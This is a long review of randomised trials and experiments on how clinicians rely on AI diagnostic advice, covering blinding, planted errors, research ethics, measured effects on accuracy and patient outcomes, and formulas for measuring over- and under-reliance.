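"Single-blind" refers to different groups in these trials. According to the registry records, the respiratory-failure trial masked only the participants, while the GPT-4 trial (Syfrah, 2023) and the Pakistani trial masked only the assessors. Readers who see "single-blind" in the abstract of *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* might assume that the physicians did not know about the planted errors. They probably did not, since the trial would make little sense otherwise, but neither registry record confirms it.

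Registering a trial can also reveal what participants are not meant to know. The AEA RCT Registry entry for the Pakistani trial gave the number of flawed vignettes in a field marked "hidden", but the public description of the intervention mentioned "deliberately flawed diagnostic information" and the title contained the words "automation bias". The registry published the entry on 30 April 2025, seven weeks before the first physician enrolled, so anyone who looked up the trial could have learned its purpose.

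Jabbour and colleagues did not run this risk, because they registered their trial in October 2023, almost nine months after it ended. But an entry made that late can't show that the researchers chose their outcomes before seeing the data, which is much of the purpose of registration. To get round this, some registries let researchers file a dated plan and keep it private until the trial is over.

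### What assessors can work out for themselves

An assessor who expects AI to help may grade more generously if she knows a physician used it. Goh and colleagues therefore did not tell their graders which arm an answer came from. They also ran GPT-4 alone on the cases three times and mixed its answers in with the physicians'. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* likewise masked the people who judged the diagnoses.

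Removing names and trial arms from the answers may not be enough to blind the graders. LLMs have a recognisable style, so a physician who pastes in part of GPT-4's answer may reveal which trial arm she was in. GPT-4's own answers would be even easier to recognise, so its high score when working alone may be partly due to graders who recognised its answers, or thought they did.

Planted errors give graders a more specific clue about which arm an answer came from. The AEA RCT Registry entry describes a rubric designed to detect "uncritical acceptance of erroneous information". Graders using this rubric probably have to know the planted errors, and an answer that repeats one is more likely to come from the arm that received it. The three unaltered vignettes don't give this clue, because both arms received the same advice for them. Researchers could check for grader bias by comparing the two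 arms' scores on those three.

A fixed scoring rule avoids the problem. Gaube and colleagues asked physicians whether they agreed with the suggested diagnosis, and scored agreement as correct only if the advice was right. This measure is cruder, because a physician who rejected wrong advice was scored as correct even if her own diagnosis was also wrong.

### Why researchers simulate the AI

Researchers who simulate the advice can choose when it is wrong. They can also attribute the same words to a machine or a person, which they couldn't do honestly with a real model's output. In the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, physicians' diagnoses were about equally accurate under either label, so some of what researchers call automation bias may be a readiness to follow advice from any source.

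The drawback of simulated advice is that people choose the errors. Gaube and colleagues gave each wrong diagnosis a set of plausible supporting findings and asked six more radiologists to check that the advice was believable. Real models can make mistakes that no radiologist would think of, and these may be easier or harder to spot. The ChestAId experiment also simulated the model's confidence, using a random whole number between 65% and 94%. This was as uninformative as the confidence shown to the dermatologists in the 2023 experiment.

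Researchers can study wrong advice without simulating it by choosing cases on which a real model fails. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* reports that, in the Japanese trial, the AI's list left out the correct diagnosis for eight of the 16 vignettes. Physicians used to a better AI still could not have known that this one failed on half the cases.

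### To warn or not to warn

If researchers tell physicians that some of the advice contains planted errors, physicians will look for them and may check every suggestion. The trial will then measure how well they find errors when they know some exist. If researchers don't mention the errors, the trial measures what physicians do when they have no particular reason for suspicion. Neither result applies directly to a hospital, where staff may have had training, heard colleagues complain about the AI or seen it fail.

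Trials that hide a model's error rate from clinicians are more realistic for some hospitals than for others. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently. It missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw one alert at a time and could not work out these figures. A trial that hides the error rate therefore reflects their practice fairly well, but it poorly reflects practice in a hospital that monitors its AI and reports the results to staff.

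The number of errors a trial needs makes the dilemma worse. If an AI is wrong in 5% of cases, about two-thirds of physicians who each read eight cases will see no wrong advice (0.95⁸ = 0.66). Researchers therefore plant far more errors than a good model would make: 25% in the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, 30% after the opening cases in the mammography experiment, and 50% in the arm with planted errors in Pakistan. But with more errors, a physician is more likely to notice one and start doubting the rest of the advice, and then she is no longer unaware.

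The protocol of the Pakistani trial, *Trust or Verify?*, deals with this partly by randomising the order of the vignettes "to prevent detection patterns". It also calls for errors that are subtle but that trained doctors should be able to identify. This balance is difficult because an obvious error alerts physicians to the purpose of the trial, while a very subtle one could mislead even a careful physician, so following it would be weak evidence of relying too much on the AI.

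A general warning that the model makes mistakes is a compromise between telling clinicians nothing and telling them how many errors were planted. The Pakistani trial admitted only physicians with at least ten hours of training in LLMs, including practice in evaluating their output, so participants had good reason to know that ChatGPT makes mistakes, even if nobody told them that the researchers had added more. That seems closer to conditions in a well-run hospital than either extreme. Dratsch and colleagues, by contrast, showed readers ten correct suggestions in a row, which gave them evidence that the system was reliable just before it became much less so.

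### What clinicians assume when nobody tells them

A clinician can't use advice without some idea of how good it is, and if researchers don't supply one, she has to guess. Suppose she thinks a patient has a 30% chance of pneumonia, and the AI's output is simply "pneumonia". If she assumes that the AI is right for 90% of patients, both with and without the disease, and that its errors are unrelated to her own, the chance rises to

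(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 79%

If she assumes the model is 60% accurate, the probability of pneumonia rises only to 39%. Two clinicians could therefore agree about the patient and both reason correctly, yet only one would diagnose pneumonia because they assumed different accuracies. A trial that doesn't tell clinicians the model's accuracy combines their results, so its findings depend partly on guesses that nobody recorded.

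Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, give some idea of what physicians assume. Their first of two experiments asked physicians to imagine treating 60 patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified each patient as having high or low sensitivity to a new drug. The labels did not predict recovery, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The researchers explained what the labels meant but deliberately gave no other information about the AI, because any description might affect trust.

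After treating all the patients and seeing who recovered, the 105 physicians in the analysis rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, above the neutral midpoint of 3. Those outcomes had given them reason to doubt the AI's labels, so the rating was not purely a first guess and, if anything, is more surprising for being favourable. Physicians with a more positive attitude to AI also tended to rate this AI as more reliable (a correlation of 0.37), as one would expect if they filled in the missing facts from their general opinions. The task was about treatment, though, and physicians would have more knowledge of their own to test the AI against in a familiar diagnostic problem.

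A vague description of a model's accuracy still leaves clinicians guessing. One physician could take "on par with experts" to mean 95% accuracy and another could take it to mean 75%. Küper and colleagues gave their dermatologists a figure of about 80%, which at least let them all start from the same fact.

### When the hidden fact is the treatment

In a disclosure trial, researchers randomise which participants learn a property of the model that other trials withhold. The preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial. According to the trial's record on Syfrah, the disclosed figure was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets.

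Researchers can't blind physicians to a disclosure the physicians are meant to read, but they can avoid telling them that other participants see something different, and they can mask the graders, as this trial did.

The control group in such a trial has its own guesses about the AI, so the trial compares a stated accuracy with an assumed one. If physicians already assume 90% accuracy, disclosing that figure may not change their reliance, however useful it might be to someone who had assumed 60%. The same disclosure could raise reliance among sceptics and lower it among enthusiasts, leaving an average effect near zero. Asking the control group to estimate the AI's accuracy would help explain such a result, preferably at the end of the trial so that the question doesn't prompt them to think about it beforehand.

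Planted errors can also make a true disclosure misleading. ChatGPT's accuracy on standard datasets was measured on its unaltered answers, but half of the recommendations in the nudge trial contained deliberate errors. The accuracy figure would therefore have misled a physician who relied on it for the six cases in front of her.

### Deception, consent and debriefing

Jabbour and colleagues did not reveal which predictions came from a biased model, but Gaube and colleagues told physicians that an AI had produced advice that people had written. That false statement is plainly deception, and it needs a stronger justification than an omission does. The justification here is that no honest design could keep the advice the same while changing its apparent source.

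Researchers can plant errors in vignettes because no patient is at risk. Knowingly giving wrong advice about a real patient would be indefensible, so researchers in live trials have to wait for the model to make its own mistakes.

Consent is harder to settle, because physicians can't fully agree to something that is hidden from them. One solution is for researchers to say at the start that they will withhold some details until the end, and let physicians decide whether to accept that. Gaube and colleagues obtained informed consent, told participants they could leave at any time, and had an exemption from full ethical review at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their account of the instructions does not include a warning that some information might be false.

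Debriefing means telling participants afterwards what the researchers concealed and why. Gaube and colleagues followed the American Psychological Association's ethics code, under which researchers should explain any deception as early as is feasible and let participants withdraw their data. The main text of their paper does not mention a debriefing, though one may have taken place. Because participation was anonymous, a physician who objected after leaving the website could not easily have withdrawn her answers.

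Debriefing also matters for medical reasons. Physicians who accept a wrong diagnosis supported by plausible findings may learn to misread X-rays. Many participants in these trials are trainees, who are the most likely to absorb the mistake. A useful debriefing would therefore identify the wrong advice and show the correct reading.

Researchers may still want to delay debriefing. Gaube and colleagues recruited by emailing staff and residents at hospitals, so a physician who learned about the wrong advice could have told a colleague who had not yet taken part. Waiting until data collection ends protects the trial, but researchers then need a way to contact everyone who took part. Debriefing also has a longer-term drawback, since physicians who learn that researchers planted errors will probably expect them in the next trial.

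### Checking whether the blinding held

Researchers can ask physicians at the end what they thought the trial was about. Open questions should come first, because a direct question such as "Did you suspect that we planted errors?" invites people to claim that they did. Researchers can then repeat the analysis without the physicians who guessed correctly. That comparison is no longer fully randomised, because physicians who notice planted errors are probably better at diagnosis.

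For assessors, a common check is to ask them to guess the arm of each answer. Bang's blinding index, calculated separately for each arm, is

(correct guesses − incorrect guesses) ÷ all answers, including "don't know"

Random guessing would give an index of 0, and identifying every answer correctly would give 1. Suppose an assessor reads 40 answers from the AI arm, guesses "AI" for 24 and "no AI" for 8, and doesn't know for the other 8. The index is (24 − 8) ÷ 40, or 0.4, which suggests that something in the answers revealed the arm. It could also mean that the assessor expected AI to help and guessed "AI" whenever an answer was good. Asking assessors why they made each guess helps to distinguish these explanations.

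Gaube and colleagues describe no such check in their paper, nor do Goh and colleagues in their methods and results, and the registry records don't mention one. The mammography experiment provides some indirect evidence that the inexperienced radiologists didn't see through the simulation, because they probably wouldn't have rated the AI so highly if they had. They gave its accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten and their own skill a median of two, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*. The simulated system was right on 38 of the 50 mammograms, or 76%.

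## Average effects on diagnosis, in test cases and in clinics

In most of the newer trials where researchers did not plant errors in the AI's advice, the advice improved clinicians' average performance on test cases. The gains range from modest to more than 20 percentage points, depending on the cases, the AI and the resources the control group could use. In ordinary care, AI has improved medical notes and helped radiologists find more breast cancers, but a large trial in primary care found no clear improvement in how patients fared.

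### The GPT-4 trials

The trial by Goh and colleagues dates from late 2023 and is now mainly of historical interest. Its average gain of 2 percentage points with GPT-4 could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −4 to 8).

This result does not rule out a real benefit. The odds that the final diagnosis was at least partly correct, a simpler measure, were 1.9 times as high with GPT-4 (interval 0.9 to 4.0). Physicians with GPT-4 also took about 82 seconds less per case, though the interval ran from 195 seconds less to 31 seconds more.

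GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the control group. The interval was wide (2 to 30 points), as expected from three runs on six cases. The researchers had also refined their prompt over several attempts, whereas physicians wrote their own, and 9 of the 25 physicians with access had used ChatGPT once or never before the trial. Goh and colleagues suggest training physicians to write prompts or building ready-made prompts into hospital software. Their trial provides only weak evidence that practice helps. Access to GPT-4 raised scores by 5 points among physicians who already used ChatGPT more than once a month and by 0 points among the rest, but the intervals overlapped heavily (−7 to 16 and −8 to 7).

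Goh led a second randomised trial of GPT-4, published in 2025, on patient-care tasks. Physicians with GPT-4 did better this time, though only modestly, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. The physicians received the case information in stages, which is closer to practice than reading a complete vignette.

### Larger gains in newer trials

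The largest gain was for rare diseases. In the trial by Chen and colleagues, adding RaDaR to an internet search raised accuracy by 21 percentage points (11 to 32). Physicians in both arms spent a little under four minutes per case. They solved only about one case in eight unaided, so a tool that suggests diseases they seldom see could improve their accuracy a lot.

RaDaR also made physicians more confident in their mistakes. They reported high or very high confidence in 66% of their wrong answers with RaDaR and 27% without it. RaDaR increased correct diagnoses, but it also increased confident mistakes as a share of all answers, from about 20% (39 of 200) to 33% (60 of 180). Confident mistakes may be more dangerous than others, since a physician who feels sure has less reason to order another test or ask a specialist.

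The copilot trial tested advice shown during a consultation. In spring 2025, 13 family physicians in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with a simulated patient, voiced by GPT-4o. In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, an AI assistant transcribed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and suggested examinations. The physicians then named up to three diagnoses. After statistical adjustment, the correct diagnosis was among them in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 62% without it, a difference of 12 points (3 to 23). For the first-named diagnosis alone, the difference was 9 points and could be due to chance (−1 to 20). Consultations with the assistant took 11% longer, or about 35 seconds.

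These figures probably overstate what the assistant would add in a clinic, because the researchers chose difficult cases and did not let physicians look anything up in either condition. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

The uncertain sign of over-reliance mentioned earlier also comes from this trial, in which physicians matched 57% of wrong suggestions when they could see them and 40% when they could not. The equivalent figures for correct suggestions, calculated from the published counts, are 82% and 64%. Showing a suggestion therefore raised agreement by 16 to 18 points whether it was right or wrong.

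That does not mean physicians followed the AI blindly. They already agreed with most of the correct suggestions without seeing them, so seeing those suggestions could change fewer answers. Seeing the suggestion seems to have changed the answer in about half of the consultations where a physician would otherwise have disagreed with correct advice, and in just over a quarter of those where the physician would have disagreed with wrong advice. These estimates are rough because each condition had only about 50 wrong suggestions.

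*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a preprint that has since been updated, reports a randomised crossover study from April 2026 that used a much newer model, GPT-5.4. The cases were based on written questions that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Each of 101 generalist physicians wrote an assessment and a management plan for six cases: two with their usual sources but no AI, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked, including AI.

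The plans covered tests, drugs and follow-up as well as diagnosis. Specialists had rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. A plan's precision was the share of its rated actions that were appropriate, and its recall was the share of all appropriate actions that it included. Actions with more severe potential harm counted for more (24 times as much for severe as for mild). The final score, called F1, combines the two:

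F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A plan with 90% precision and 40% recall scores only 55%, so a short plan can score poorly even if nearly everything in it is right.

Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than with their usual sources alone, and Wu and colleagues describe the gains as modest. The difference was larger between answers where physicians actually used AI and answers where they didn't. That comparison is weaker evidence, because physicians chose whether to use the AI, and those who did may have differed in skill or had different cases.

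| Trial | Control condition | Outcome | Average effect of AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | Usual sources, no LLM | Score for diagnostic reasoning | +2 points (−4 to 8) |
| Chen and colleagues | Internet, no LLM | Correct diagnoses of rare diseases | +21 points (11 to 32) |
| *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* | No aids | Correct diagnosis among up to three | +12 points (3 to 23) |
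| Wu and colleagues | Usual sources, no AI | Severity-weighted F1 for the management plan | Higher with AI (adjusted P < 0.05) |

Better models may explain part of the improvement since 2023, but the trials can't show how much. The copilot ran on GPT-4o and its smaller version, both old by 2026, and it produced a larger gain than GPT-4 had against a control group with no reference sources.

### Why a clinician with AI can score below the AI alone

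Physicians who used AI in the study by Wu and colleagues still scored lower than many AI systems working alone. One reason is that they used it little. Only 72 of the 101 physicians exchanged any messages with the GPT-5.4 chatbot the researchers provided, and those who did sent an average of 1.8 messages per case. The transcripts also show that physicians left many of GPT-5.4's appropriate recommendations out of their plans. Sending more messages was not associated with higher scores, so short conversations were probably not the only problem.

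The scoring may explain part of the gap. An LLM graded the plans, and it often counted an action as missing if the writer had only implied it. A physician may leave out advice to come back if symptoms get worse because it seems too obvious, while an LLM will readily list it. Wu and colleagues also used eight LLMs to draft the possible actions, so the rubric may favour actions that LLMs tend to mention. However, specialists rated every action, physicians received nearly the same instructions as the LLMs, and the grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other.

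An AI can score higher than physicians and still be unsafe. The AIs' own recommendations could have caused severe harm in 3% to 25% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which a physician would miss by checking only whether each recommendation is sensible.

Complementarity means that a clinician and an AI together do better than either would alone. Suppose a clinician is right in 70 of 100 cases and an AI in 80, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are right in 56 cases, only the AI in 24, only the clinician in 14, and neither in 6. If the clinician keeps every answer that both got right, and the last six stay wrong, the number of correct final answers is

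56 + 24s + 14r

Here *s* is the share of correct advice she follows when her own answer was wrong, and *r* is the share of wrong advice she rejects when her own answer was right.

If she can't tell good advice from bad and follows the AI equally often when it is right and when it is wrong, then *r* equals 1 − *s* and the total becomes 70 + 10*s*. This lies between her own score and the AI's, so together they can't outscore the AI. To get above 80, she has to reject wrong advice at more than 1.7 times the rate at which she rejects correct advice (24 ÷ 14).

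A more accurate AI makes complementarity harder to achieve. Suppose the AI is right in 95 of 100 cases and the clinician in 70. Only the AI is right in 28.5 cases, and only the clinician in 3.5. For the pair to outperform the AI, she would have to reject its wrong advice at more than eight times the rate at which she rejects its correct advice. Even if she never gave up a correct answer of her own, the pair would do worse than the AI if she rejected more than about 12% of its corrections. She would still do much better with the AI than alone, so a trial can find a large benefit to clinicians without finding complementarity.

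Complementarity also requires the clinician to be right in some cases where the AI is wrong; otherwise, she can at best match it. Wu and colleagues found that physicians and GPT-5.4 missed different things. If physicians had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or GPT-5.4's advice alone. This is a calculation, not a result that physicians achieved. The ratings also ignored costs, so combined plans were not marked down for the expense of extra tests.

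In the copilot trial, the odds of a correct answer were 1.24 times as high for assisted physicians as for the AI alone, but the interval ran from 0.45 to 3.44, so assisted physicians could be clearly better or clearly worse.

### Why gains differ between readers

AI can improve clinicians' average accuracy while making some of them less accurate. In the 2024 study of 140 radiologists, each radiologist read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions and gave the probability of 15 findings on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers measured error as the distance between each probability and a reference value. Across all findings, the AI's effect on individual radiologists ranged from a 1.4-point reduction in error to a 1.3-point increase. Their errors without AI were between 6 and 14 points, so these changes were large enough to alter how a radiologist compared with colleagues. The range was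 much wider for judging whether the X-ray was abnormal at all, from a 5.6-point reduction in error to an 8.9-point increase.

Chance explains some of this spread, because each radiologist read only 60 patients' X-rays. After a correction that pulls extreme results towards the average, the half who benefited most still improved by about 0.5 points, and the other half got worse by about 0.4. The average effect was close to zero.

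A hospital might want to give the AI only to radiologists who would benefit, but the researchers could not identify them in advance. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict who gained. Neither did skill, when the researchers measured it on one set of cases and the AI's effect on another. When they used the same cases for both, weaker radiologists seemed to gain more, but this was due to regression to the mean.

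The copilot trial probably has this problem. Its authors report that the assistant raised accuracy by 44 points on the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 8 points on the easiest quarter. They counted a case as hard if unassisted physicians in the same trial often got it wrong, but each case had only about three unassisted consultations, so bad luck alone could make a case count as hard. They ranked physicians' ability in a similar way and found a gain of 35 points in the weakest quarter and none in the strongest. They treat these results as hypotheses to test.

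In the radiology study, radiologists benefited more when the AI's prediction was closer to the truth, both across all findings and for about half of them individually. This suggests that hospitals would do better to identify cases in which the AI is unreliable than to choose which radiologists may use it.

### Patients in primary care

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested an LLM with real patients at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in clinical medicine, provide care there. The tool, AI Consult, analysed what the officer typed into the patient's record, suggested diagnoses and treatments, and flagged possible problems in green, yellow or red. The researchers randomised 103 officers to work with or without it, and analysed data from 9,347 patients who attended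 between April and July 2025.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%), but after adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher.

The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, probably because the researchers randomised officers rather than patients, which left the arms with different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI arm and 9% in the control arm. The adjusted result, which is the fairer comparison, is about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to 1 more, so the trial does not establish whether the AI reduced failures.

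Few patients in primary care become seriously ill soon after a visit, and many would recover whatever the clinician did. A trial might therefore need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on outcomes such as hospital admission or death, according to NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026).

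The evidence for better decisions is stronger. Experts reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits without knowing which trial arm each visit was in. With AI, the odds that the recorded diagnosis was appropriate were 1.74 times as high (1.28 to 2.36), and the odds that the treatment plan was appropriate were 1.71 times as high (1.25 to 2.34). In an earlier study of 39,849 visits to clinics run by the same company, clinicians who used the tool also made fewer diagnostic errors. The reduction was 16%, or about one error for every 18 visits.

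Both findings depend heavily on what clinicians wrote down. A tool that checks the record gives them a reason to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. For specific conditions, Agweyu and colleagues found no significant difference in correct antibiotic use, new diagnoses of high blood pressure, or wrongly prescribed malaria drugs. Officers with AI identified slightly fewer adults as at risk of diabetes (50% against 54%). Several of these comparisons involved few patients, so real differences could have gone undetected.

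### Breast-cancer screening

The Swedish MASAI trial used AI to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram, whereas in Sweden's standard screening two radiologists read every one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's latest results. The main outcome was interval cancer, breast cancer that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. A rise in interval cancers would suggest that radiologists were missing more tumours.

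The researchers randomised 105,915 eligible women between April 2021 and December 2022, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. In the AI arm, the software sent some mammograms to one radiologist and others to two. Interval cancers occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 without it, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). These rates correspond to roughly 82 women with AI and 93 without it.

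In MASAI, a non-inferiority trial, AI-supported screening was not worse than standard screening by more than a margin set in advance. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the result does not establish that AI reduces them. Sensitivity was higher with AI than the 73.8% for standard screening, and specificity was 98.5% in both arms, according to epocrates. In a 2023 interim analysis, radiologists found 244 cancers with AI and 203 without it, and AI reduced the number of readings by 44%.

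For a screening programme short of radiologists, this is strong evidence, because it comes from real patients and a comparison with normal practice. It is weaker evidence of how advice affects a radiologist's judgement. The AI also changed how many people read each mammogram, so the effect of its advice can't be separated from the effect of concentrating radiologists' time on the riskier images.

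### What average effects reveal about reliance

A gain of 12 percentage points could mean that clinicians corrected 12 mistakes in every 100 cases and made no new ones, or that they corrected 20 and made 8 new ones. Distinguishing these possibilities requires recording clinicians' judgements before they see the AI's advice, which few of these trials did.

Chen and colleagues asked for an unaided diagnosis first, but they report average accuracy at each stage, not how many correct first answers physicians abandoned. Physicians with RaDaR could also search the internet, so a changed answer may not have come from RaDaR. In the copilot trial, suggestions appeared throughout the conversation, so there was no clear point to ask for a diagnosis before the advice began. Wu and colleagues' transcripts show which recommendations physicians left out, but not which of the ones they included they would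 have thought of anyway.

The red alerts in Kenya give some direct evidence from ordinary care. The AI issued a red alert when it classified something in the record as wrong or harmful, so the officer had already written something that the advice could contradict. Experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated the AI's output as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92%, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the officer's response unjustified in 72%.

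Under-reliance therefore seems to have been the more common problem when AI Consult flagged a serious concern with a red alert. The experts may have judged some officers too harshly, since an officer who examined the patient may have known things that were missing from the record. A review of red alerts would also miss any wrong diagnosis that the AI marked green, which the officer had less reason to reconsider.

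## How reliance is measured

A clinician relies on AI advice when she follows it and would have decided differently without it. Researchers therefore can't measure reliance from agreement with the AI alone. They also need evidence of what she would have decided without the advice, usually the diagnosis she made before seeing it.

### Agreement, trust and accuracy

The agreement rate is the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice, and it can be high even when clinicians don't rely on the AI. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. 35% of the clinicians' estimates fell within the AI's two-week range before they saw its advice, and 70% did afterwards. About half of the final agreement was therefore not due to the AI.

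People can rely on advice without trusting it. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who distrusts a bank adviser but still decides that taking the advice is the best option. In the review by Strong and colleagues, 41 of the 57 healthcare studies that measured trust used self-reports.

Self-reports are a poor substitute for observing behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own reliance correlated at 0.43 with how often they followed the AI, which accounts for only about 18% of the variation. Nicolson and colleagues note that in the sepsis trial by Nagendran and colleagues, doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how much the explanations changed their prescriptions.

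Nor does a gain in accuracy measure reliance, since the average can hide new mistakes.

### How often and how far clinicians move

The simplest measure of reliance is the switching rate:

switching rate = changes to the AI's answer ÷ cases where the first answer differed from the AI's

The switch rate is the share of disagreements with the AI in which clinicians change their answer to match its advice. Calculating it requires the first answer, the advice and the final answer, but not the correct diagnosis. Raees and Papangelis found this measure in 8 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. Some researchers divide the number of switches by all decisions instead of by disagreements, which gives a much lower figure when clinicians and the AI mostly agree.

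For numerical judgements, such as a probability or an age, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

The clinician in the opening example first gave pneumonia a 30% chance, saw the AI's estimate of 80%, and ended at 65%. Her weight of advice is (65 − 30) ÷ (80 − 30), or 0.7, so she moved 70% of the way to the AI's estimate. A value of 0 would mean she hadn't moved, and 1 would mean she had adopted the AI's estimate. The value would be below 0 if she had moved away from that estimate and above 1 if she had overshot it.

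The formula is unreliable when the first estimate is close to the AI's, because the divisor is then near zero. Nicolson and colleagues therefore excluded estimates less than a week from the AI's. The average weight in their study was 0.65, but clinicians varied widely. Two of the ten agreed with the AI on every image, while another agreed on 29%.

Neither measure shows whether a clinician was right to move towards the AI's estimate. For numerical estimates, Nicolson and colleagues call it over-reliance if a clinician moves closer to the AI when its estimate was worse than her own first one, and under-reliance if she fails to move closer when it was better. This definition doesn't require a threshold for how close an estimate must be to count as correct, but it can classify a good decision as a mistake. Suppose a fetus is 196 days old, the clinician first says 190 and the AI says 204. The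 AI's error is larger (8 days against 6), so revising her estimate to 196 counts as over-reliance, even though 196 is exactly right.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

For diagnoses that are either right or wrong, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

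relative self-reliance = right first answers kept after wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

Both measures require a known correct diagnosis and the clinician's answer before seeing the AI's advice. A clinician who used the advice perfectly would score 100% on each. They are the *s* and *r* in the earlier calculation of how many cases a clinician and an AI get right together.

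Researchers need to read the two figures together, as Schemmer and colleagues' experiment shows. They asked 199 people recruited online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with AI advice that was wrong half the time. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. Schemmer and colleagues took the second figure as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. But it also means that participants followed wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as they followed right advice. They seem to have kept most of their answers regardless of the AI's advice.

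A useful check is therefore the gap between how often people accept right advice and how often they give in to wrong advice:

gap = relative AI reliance − (100% − relative self-reliance)

The difference was 1.5 percentage points in the hotel experiment, and it rose to about 8 points when the AI highlighted the words behind its judgement. For the dermatologists in the 2023 skin-lesion experiment, the difference was about −4 points (10% minus 14%), which shows no ability to spot an error.

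Even a positive gap doesn't prove that people evaluated the advice. People whose first answer is right are often more confident in it, and may keep it for that reason alone.

Some researchers combine both kinds of case in a single score, which can rise without any improvement in judgement. Suppose the AI is right in 80 of 100 disagreements. People who follow it 10 percentage points more often, whether or not its advice is right, will gain 8 right answers and lose 2. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a preprint, explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 points, but their effect on how often people followed the AI did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. Reporting the two measures separately shows such a shift. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), also a preprint, found that explanations containing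 examples were associated with higher relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance.

### A worked case: 736 decisions about skin disease

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, a preprint from August 2026, Chanda, Wies and colleagues recorded all the data these measures require. They tested CORA, an LLM that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook and shows the passages it used. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first without CORA. After each answer, they saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, and then kept or changed their own. The researchers used mistakes CORA had actually made, and the invitation did not warn physicians that some of its answers were wrong.

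Accuracy rose from 70.8% (521 of 736 decisions) to 82.6% (608 of 736). Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and lost 23 right ones, and the difference of 87 is the whole gain of 11.8 percentage points. The published counts also make it possible to work out all four combinations of right and wrong:

| First answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 (98.7%) |
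| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 (64.3%) |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 (64.6%) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

Relative AI reliance is 110 ÷ 171, or 64.3% (95% confidence interval 57% to 71%). Relative self-reliance is 31 ÷ 48, or 64.6% (51% to 78%). Physicians changed 23 answers from right to wrong, and CORA's advice was wrong in 17 of these cases. In the other six, the advice had matched the physician's right answer, so following it can't explain the change.

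The gap is about 29 points, far larger than in the hotel or skin-lesion experiments. Chanda and colleagues conclude that physicians were selective, and that automation bias in the sense of blind deference would have pushed relative self-reliance towards zero. They place the result in the "appropriate reliance" region of their chart, where both measures are above 50%. Schemmer and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which reliance is appropriate only if the person and the AI together outperform each of them alone. The physicians did not meet this standard because, even with CORA's help, they did not outperform CORA alone, which was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%).

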